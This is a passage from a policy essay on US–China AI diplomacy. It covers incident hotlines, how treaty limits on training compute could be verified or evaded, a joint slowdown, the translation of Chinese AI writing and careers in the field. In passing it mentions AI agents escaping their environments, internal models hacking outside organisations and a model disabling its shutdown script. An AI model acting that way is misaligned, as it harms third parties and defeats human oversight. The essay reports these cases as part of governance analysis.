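An attacker could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It believes Washington would promptly report 80% of accidents and falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents. A report would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that the incident was an accident from 50% to 80%, while silence would lower it to 20%.

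A channel makes silence more alarming. If the American company takes a day to find its escaped agent, Beijing may spend that day growing more confident that it is under attack. A late warning might then look like an excuse that officials invented after Chinese investigators traced the intrusion. An early message saying that Washington doesn't yet know what happened would be better, even though it contains little information.

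A false alarm can also do damage. If Washington wrongly warned that an escaped AI agent had entered China's payment system, Chinese banks might shut the system down for a day. After two or three such mistakes, officials might ignore a real warning. And a detailed warning may reveal an unrepaired software flaw that the recipient's own hackers could use. Engineers on both sides could practise with invented incidents to learn how much detail is enough.

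### What was still missing in November?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. By mid-November, the governments had published none of these. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning.

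The memorandum on military crisis communications was also unfinished, although the two sides had agreed in September to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Military officials from both countries discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But on 15 November the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the negotiations. There appears to be no public record of the memorandum being signed since then.

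### Which promises are easiest to check?

The channel would help after an incident. Agreements that limit what governments and companies do could prevent some incidents, but some agreements are much easier to check than others.

**Declarations** come first only because they require so little. Anyone can see that a government has made one, but its rival may have no way to find out whether it is keeping a promise such as human control of nuclear weapons.

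**Published safety frameworks** are a little more demanding, because outsiders can compare a company's promises with its later disclosures but still need an auditor to see what happens inside the company. The White House has made compliance harder to check by keeping its voluntary testing framework secret, because Chinese officials can't tell whether American companies are following it without knowing what it requires.

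A foreign laboratory can repeat **tests before release** fairly easily on open-weight models, but not on closed ones without the developer's help. An agreement on such tests would also miss some of the most worrying systems. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked outside organisations in July were internal. A rule about releases would also need to cover the tests themselves and any use of a model inside the company.

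Limits on large training runs require someone to know where the computers are and what they are being used for. Requiring only advance notice would be less demanding. Ruhl suggests that the two countries notify each other of major training runs, much as the 1971 agreement covered planned missile launches. A government that gave notice would lose no computing power, and its rival could see whether a large data centre had been busy without explanation.

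**A joint slowdown in development** is the hardest to check, because progress also comes from better ideas, which people can develop without an especially large computer.

### How could inspectors check computing?

Researchers have proposed four main ways to check limits on training:

| Method | What it could detect | How to evade it | What it exposes | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts** | Missing or undeclared chips | Smuggling, secret production | Factory output and customers | Good public estimates, but no treaty system |
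| **Data-centre inspection** | Undeclared computers or false claims about their use | Hidden sites, moving work before a visit | Security, layout and hardware | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| **Records of computing use** | Work that does not match what the company declared | Unrecorded connections or computers | Possibly training data and methods | Research methods |
| **Hardware-based proofs** | What a chip ran, or whether it had permission | Tampering, older chips | Chip designs and possible weak points | Mostly proposals and early designs |

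AI chips are easier to count because a few companies dominate the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, one makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to data centres. To count Huawei's chips, though, they would need access to factories in China.

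Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster could then contain at most around a million chips, which would still be very large.

Physical inspection is the most familiar method, since international inspectors already visit nuclear sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now but hard to scale, because visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of inspection includes surprise visits, taking hardware samples apart and continuous monitoring for active deception. The paper cites a judgement that this is not yet feasible.

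Inspectors also need to know what the computers have been doing. One method is for a company to save copies of its model throughout training. An inspector then repeats randomly chosen parts of the run and checks whether the results match the saved copies. If the company had faked 5% of the run, repeating 60 parts would expose it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). But the inspector may need the company's data and code, and this method wouldn't reveal a run that the company never declared.

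*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, which is to record fingerprints of the data passing between a data centre's computers and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data does. The advantage for the United States and China is that they would not have to agree on a processor that both trust. The fingerprints are only raw evidence, and someone would still have to use them to check what the company says it did.

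Hardware-based proofs would build the check into the chip. A chip might keep a signed record of its work, or stop running unless it regularly receives a new licence. Either method could reduce the need for inspectors, but licensing would let whoever issues the licences shut down a country's computers. Chinese officials would have good reason to refuse such chips from an American company. A chip that only reports activity, with a design both sides can examine, would be easier to accept.

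### How much training could a country hide?

Hidden computers are the hardest part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips can use cooling equipment like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

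Whether this matters depends on the limit. Four published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 computing operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's maximum, a hidden site would need this long to reach each limit:

| Limit, in operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^24** | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
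| **10^25** | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| **10^26** | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| **10^27** | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A limit of 10^27 therefore looks fairly easy to check. To break it within a year, a country would need nearly 100,000 chips in one place, or many smaller sites working together. A limit of 10^24 looks close to impossible to check, because a country could break it in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss.

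These estimates are uncertain. The 10,000-chip figure comes from one analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could also disguise its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to hide.

A computing limit would also become easier to evade over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a limit of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^26 after about two years, and to 10^24 after just over six, to block the same systems. Governments could use those years to improve safety or their inspection methods, but a computing limit would not be a permanent solution.

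### What would a joint slowdown involve?

Support for a joint slowdown in AI development grew in 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not describe how the slowdown should work.

In September the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged the two governments to start discussing one. It did not expect a treaty. It wanted them to:

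1. set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
2. define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
3. create a working group on testing and restrictions, and set a date for it to meet
4. declare that research on alignment and control should be public
5. issue a presidential statement on loss of control and a possible slowdown.

The September summit produced an agreement on the first but only part of the third, a promise of further talks. The Center for American Progress argues that the fourth would be worth doing even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too. This is a good argument for methods that only make a model easier to control, but some alignment research also makes models more capable.

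The second proposal deserves more attention. A post from China's state broadcaster had also asked for a distinction between real security threats and ordinary technological competition. If the two sides named a specific danger in advance, such as a model that repeatedly escapes its test environment, they could slow down when they found it without first agreeing to slow everything. They would still have to agree on who decides whether the danger has appeared, and a company might stop looking for evidence that would force it to pause.

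Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September, saying "We can't pause" because China would not. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. Even if China agreed, though, its compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors could look for large training runs and interview employees, but they would struggle to tell whether a company was using its permitted computers to invent more efficient methods, especially if AI systems were doing the research. A joint slowdown would probably have to start with a few visible activities, such as the largest training runs.

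### Could anyone verify an AI agreement?

A training run that needs 100,000 chips also needs a building, a cooling system and about 100 megawatts of power, which are much harder to hide than software. An agreement that covers such runs would therefore be easier to check than one that covers software alone. Sceptics often say that nobody could check an AI agreement, because software is easy to copy and hide. They are right about some agreements, since no inspector could reliably enforce a ban on a particular algorithm or recover every copy of a model after its weights had become public.

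Inspectors don't need to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued that verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily important violation in time to respond. A small secret experiment might not matter under that standard, but a secret run far beyond the limit would.

Imperfect inspection can also deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a penalty of 2 failed when inspectors caught only half the racers. A penalty of 4 would work, because a racer would then lose 2 on average. But it is hard to find such a penalty that one nuclear power can impose on another. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say what should happen after inspectors find a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

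*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington free-market think tank R Street, makes a broader case against enforceable limits. R Street supports crisis channels but fears that other countries would catch up if the United States restrained its companies. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The biological treaty had no inspectors, which supports the case for verification. The naval treaty is harder for supporters of verification to explain, because it collapsed after Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, even though battleships are difficult to hide.

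An AI agreement could fail in the same way even if every inspection worked. Its drafters could require a country to give, say, a year's notice before leaving and to accept inspections until the year was over, so that the other side had time to respond. The two governments could reasonably start by telling each other about the largest training runs, because they could then learn how well they can check each other before either gave up any computing power.

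## What can translators and China specialists contribute?

An American official who receives a Chinese warning, or an inspector who reads a Chinese company's account of a training run, needs someone who knows what the Chinese words mean in that setting. Such people are scarcer in the United States than their counterparts in China. Jeffrey Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, described this imbalance in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019). He observed that big Western developments appeared in Chinese within a day or two because China's technology press is so competitive. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes his view that most Chinese researchers can read English and that "the reverse is not true" of translation into English.

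Western writing still reaches China quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and the popular account AI Era summarised it for Chinese readers a day later. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study of 61 Chinese articles and posts about that essay and three others. Most of the 61 had between 1,000 and 100,000 views.

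Chinese editors often changed what they passed on. All four essays discussed competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it. One financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Someone who read only these versions might not know that Amodei campaigns for tighter chip controls. AI Frontiers calls the Chinese response sympathetic, but 85% of the pieces took no position, so they are better evidence that Chinese readers know these ideas than that they accept them.

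Americans can be unaware that people in China are debating AI's risks. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about these risks, and worried that the United States would move too slowly. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Huang Tiejun of Peking University co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence in 2021. In a Stag Hunt, where each side will cooperate only if it expects the other to, a mistake like Mahnken's can be enough to start a race.

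Translation can also correct exaggerated fears. When Western headlines claimed that Chinese technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI, Ding translated an essay by the investor Li Guofei, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li wrote that "pitifully few" Tencent engineers worked only on improving algorithms.

### Who translates, and for whom

Four projects do much of the work of bringing Chinese writing on AI to English readers:

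- **ChinAI** is Ding's newsletter, with more than 350 issues. He translates articles and reports, sometimes after a vote by readers, and explains what struck him.
- **CSET**, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has its own translation team. Its manager spent 14 years at the CIA, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*. He also maintains a public glossary of Chinese technical terms. CSET translates some documents free for the American government, universities and nonprofits.
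- **DigiChina**, at Stanford, translates laws and policies and asks specialists to comment. For China's main privacy law, DigiChina collected translations from the whole legislative process.
- **Concordia AI** writes its English newsletter from Beijing. In September and October 2026 Concordia AI published four regular briefs, on subjects that included draft AI laws, export controls and ByteDance's new safety department.

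Concordia also helped write the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, so its staff know the field well but report on people they work with.

These projects show that translators can supply officials and researchers with useful texts. There seems to be no study of whether a translation changed a decision. The case for more such projects rests on the reasonable judgement that officials make fewer mistakes when they can read what the other side wrote.

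The same skills are also useful for competition between the two countries. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how its researchers analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement documents to learn which AI products the army wanted. Such research may cause other translators and specialists, including those working on AI safety, to lose access to useful documents. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American think-tank research based on open Chinese sources had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to Chinese databases.

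### How the books reached China

Books take longer to publish in Chinese than articles, because a Chinese publisher has to buy the rights and hire a translator. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want. One contributor to *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested offering to buy 1,000 copies to persuade a publisher. CITIC, a large Chinese publisher, brought the book out in 2020. 80,000 Hours writes that the Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* both benefited from native speakers' advice on the translation.

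Such advisers can catch mistakes that a good general translator might miss. For example, one possible Chinese term for "existential risk", 生存危机, looks a lot like 生化危机, the Chinese name of a computer game about zombies. It helps to catch such mistakes before publication, because a bad term is hard to withdraw once a book has spread it.

Hunan Science & Technology Press published a Chinese edition of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, a book about the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. CHAI's *"The Alignment Problem" Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024) announced that the book had won a Chinese award for imported books. The prize is evidence that the book found an appreciative audience, but not that any developer changed its practice.

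### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". *Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system from threats in that world. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers could see that its priorities had changed. Readers of a Chinese newspaper that translated both words as *anquan* would have seen the same name before and after.

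In July 2024 the Party leadership adopted a major policy document that included the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the official English version, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", and a more direct one, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". In this clause, 人工智能安全 could equally be translated as "AI security".

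| Translation | What the system would do | What an American reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Establish an AI **safety** supervision system | Prevent AI from harming the public, as a drug regulator prevents harm from medicines | China's leaders fear accidents and may welcome talks on testing |
| Establish an AI **security** supervision system | Protect the state and its networks from hackers, foreign suppliers and perhaps critics | China's leaders want more control, and "AI safety" talks would serve that aim |

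The context favours the translation "safety". The clause comes in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biological hazards and disaster relief. A separate section covers the content of generative AI. Sheehan is therefore confident that the clause is not about censoring chatbots. But the words just before it concern cybersecurity, and the whole section is about national security. Later official commentaries did not settle which dangers the leaders had in mind. One mentioned jobs and privacy, while another, in *People's Daily*, called for research on the safety of large models.

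Chinese leaders have long said that AI should be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan thinks the phrase was about national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, though a safety researcher might take "controllable" to mean that people can stop the system.

Translated titles are also a poor guide to what a document covers. DigiChina's translators chose "security" for *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), which discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the public worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. CSET's translators chose "safety" for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft standard that mainly aims to stop AI from producing content the Party dislikes. They explained this in a note at the top because the title alone would mislead most English readers.

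Ding and Sheehan write "safety/security" when the meaning is unclear, which is honest but leaves readers to work out the intended sense. Researchers writing in The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, go much further and conclude that Beijing's definition of AI safety puts the regime's security above human wellbeing. The censorship rules support that conclusion, but the 2024 clause fits it less well.

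Zhao wants Chinese engineers to reserve *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), which is associated with guards and protection, for security. In Zhao's example, the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every known hazard. An attacker then installs a false software update that changes how the car detects obstacles. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the list of hazards without asking how the company verifies its updates. Zhao accepts that existing laws and standards will keep their names, so the new word may take years to catch on, if it does at all. Diplomats can avoid the ambiguity sooner by saying what happened, such as "a model disabled its shutdown script", instead of calling it an AI safety incident.

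### What can machine translation do?

Anyone can now use a chatbot to translate a Chinese regulation into English in about a minute, which has largely ended the shortage of rough translations. *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 matched junior translators but trailed more experienced ones, especially in specialised fields. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so that result probably understates what current models can do.

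Some translation errors are hard to notice because the translation reads well. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* retells a Chinese translator's example of an English abstract that said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. The researchers meant that there was too little evidence to support the claim, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced Chinese sentences meaning that some evidence existed. The same mistake in a report on whether a model resists shutdown could make a doubtful result look alarming.

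Translators increasingly let a machine write the first draft. In August 2026 the newsletter Sinocism published an English version of Li's (2026) essay *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, credited as "Translated by ChatGPT, edited by Sinocism.com". Here the specialist mainly chose the text and corrected the draft.

Even an accurate translation can mislead. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". An English reader may take this to mean a machine with feelings, but Logogram suggests that Zhang probably means a system that has long-term goals, understands its situation and can plan. A current chatbot might explain this too, but only if the reader suspects a problem and asks.

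Choosing which texts to translate matters more as translation gets cheaper. A translator who picks only scientists' warnings will make China look more worried than it is, while one who picks only army contracts will make it look more threatening. The Loop's *Lost in translation* argues that having Mandarin speakers or AI tools does not guarantee understanding. In one of its examples, Western governments recognised China's drive to make its own chips too late, although Chinese sources had pointed to it for years. Such signals are easier to pick out in hindsight, but the example shows that access to documents was not enough.

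### How much authority does a text have?

A Politburo study session on AI signals that the subject is a top political priority, according to AI Safety in China. The Politburo held one in April 2025, its first since 2018. A report from a state think tank carries less weight, though it shows what advisers are considering. AI Safety in China described one such report, which accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked the danger a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

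A "model law" may have no official standing. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* attributes one to legal scholars at Nanjing University, the third group to write such a draft. A headline saying that China had drafted an AI law would misdescribe any of the three drafts.

A famous mistake of this kind involved *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese air force colonels about how a weaker country might fight a stronger one, including by financial and computer attacks. Its Chinese subtitle presented the book as two officers' thoughts on future war. A 2002 English edition was instead subtitled *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, which made their ideas sound like a government plan.

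The Chinese companies' safety pledge of December 2024 caused a similar dispute. Singer said it showed "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers, and Colville of the China Media Project replied that Singer had given it too much weight. The criticism is fair, but Colville's own most striking examples, such as questions that treat public artwork as possible terrorism, come from the sample questions. These were marketed as a supplement to the binding standards and have less authority.

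Logogram offers some ways to judge whether a Chinese scientist's warnings are sincere. Speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences are unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners, and it also helps to compare what scientists say with the work they do. Huang Tiejun has called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, but the academy he chairs has not published much safety research. Zhou Bowen, who says safety should advance as fast as capability, runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on dangerous AI abilities. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks, though he may well be right about them.

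### Other work for China specialists

80,000 Hours also recommends technical research, governance research and policy advice. Safety researchers at Chinese companies can improve the models directly and, once senior, help write industry standards, but their work may mostly speed up their employer's AI development.

**Safety researchers at Chinese universities** can publish openly and teach students who may later join those companies. Some already work with industry, as Peking University researchers have with Alibaba on alignment. Their discoveries could still make models more capable, as training on human feedback did, but these discoveries put less direct pressure on a company's rivals.

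Governance researchers at Chinese universities and think tanks can use their institutions' ties to the state to reach officials, but an adviser who helps design a testing system may later see regulators use it for censorship. Their influence is also uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says much of the academic debate now seems to have little effect on policy. Researchers at groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, in Britain, have more freedom to look for agreements that serve both countries. But they are further from Chinese decision-making and could confidently give advice that no Chinese official would accept.

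**Policy advisers in companies** can set internal rules for risky models and help draft standards. Some of these jobs have unexpected titles, such as DeepSeek's "AGI Legal Counsel". 80,000 Hours warns that an adviser may appear to work on safety while mainly helping the company succeed. In an American or British company, a China specialist could start safety research with Chinese academics or explain how an announcement will sound in Beijing. This work might expose the company to hostile press or politicians at home.

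**Think-tank analysts** in the United States and Britain brief officials, speak to journalists and sometimes join unofficial dialogues. Experts from CSET, the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI have testified before the congressional commission on China. Their testimony is evidence of access to policymakers, but it doesn't show that their advice made anyone safer. Analysts may also feel pressure to write about how to beat China, which would strengthen the case for racing.

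80,000 Hours recommends these careers on the basis of judgement and does not compare outcomes for people who chose them. The best-documented influence in this field is the spread of red lines into Chinese safety documents, but that involved eminent scientists and former officials, so it is little evidence of what a newcomer could achieve.

### How many people do this work?

In 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full time on coordination between China and the West. It reached this figure by guessing that fewer than 1,000 people worked on AI governance worldwide and that less than a tenth of them focused on this problem. It based the second guess on staff counts at two organisations, where three out of 60 people worked on China.

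Three people out of 60 are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 60 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people in a field of 1,000. Both organisations were also Western, so the count may have missed people in China.

There appears to be no newer count. The field has probably grown, since the China AI Bulletin now also monitors Chinese sources for people working on international coordination. In May 2026 ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* advertised jobs at the foundation Coefficient Giving for grantmakers with a China background. Neither fact shows how large the field is now, so 100 should not be quoted as its size in 2026.

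### Who can take these jobs?

Most jobs in China require strong Mandarin and familiarity with the culture. Citizenship matters most for work close to the Chinese government. A foreigner who handles sensitive information there risks prosecution under the State Secrets Law. Technical jobs are more open to foreigners, and in October 2025 China introduced the K visa to attract scientists and engineers from abroad.

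American jobs that need a security clearance are open only to citizens, and close ties to China can disqualify even citizens. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that long stays in China or regular contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. But the Boren Awards, which fund study abroad for future federal employees, list China as a preferred destination, and Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal* before becoming deputy national security adviser in 2019. Working as a foreign journalist probably causes fewer problems than working for an institution tied to the Chinese state.

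The law firm Nixon Peabody noticed that US investigations of researchers with ties to China rose sharply in early 2025. Many of the people with the best language skills and contacts for this work, including Chinese scientists in the United States, may therefore attract the most suspicion. Britain has vetted Chinese applicants for postgraduate study in AI since 2020. In China, studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify people from some police jobs.

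Sanctions can also close off a career. In March 2021 China barred several European researchers and institutions from travelling to or doing business with the country, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China. In the United States, having worked at Huawei, Z.ai, SenseTime or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which all face trade restrictions, could make it harder to get a clearance or join a sensitive project later. Two years at the Beijing Academy might teach an American more about Chinese AI safety than reading translated papers would, but might also rule out the government job where that knowledge would be most useful. Anyone considering such a job would do well to first ask people in the office they hope to join later how it would affect their chances.
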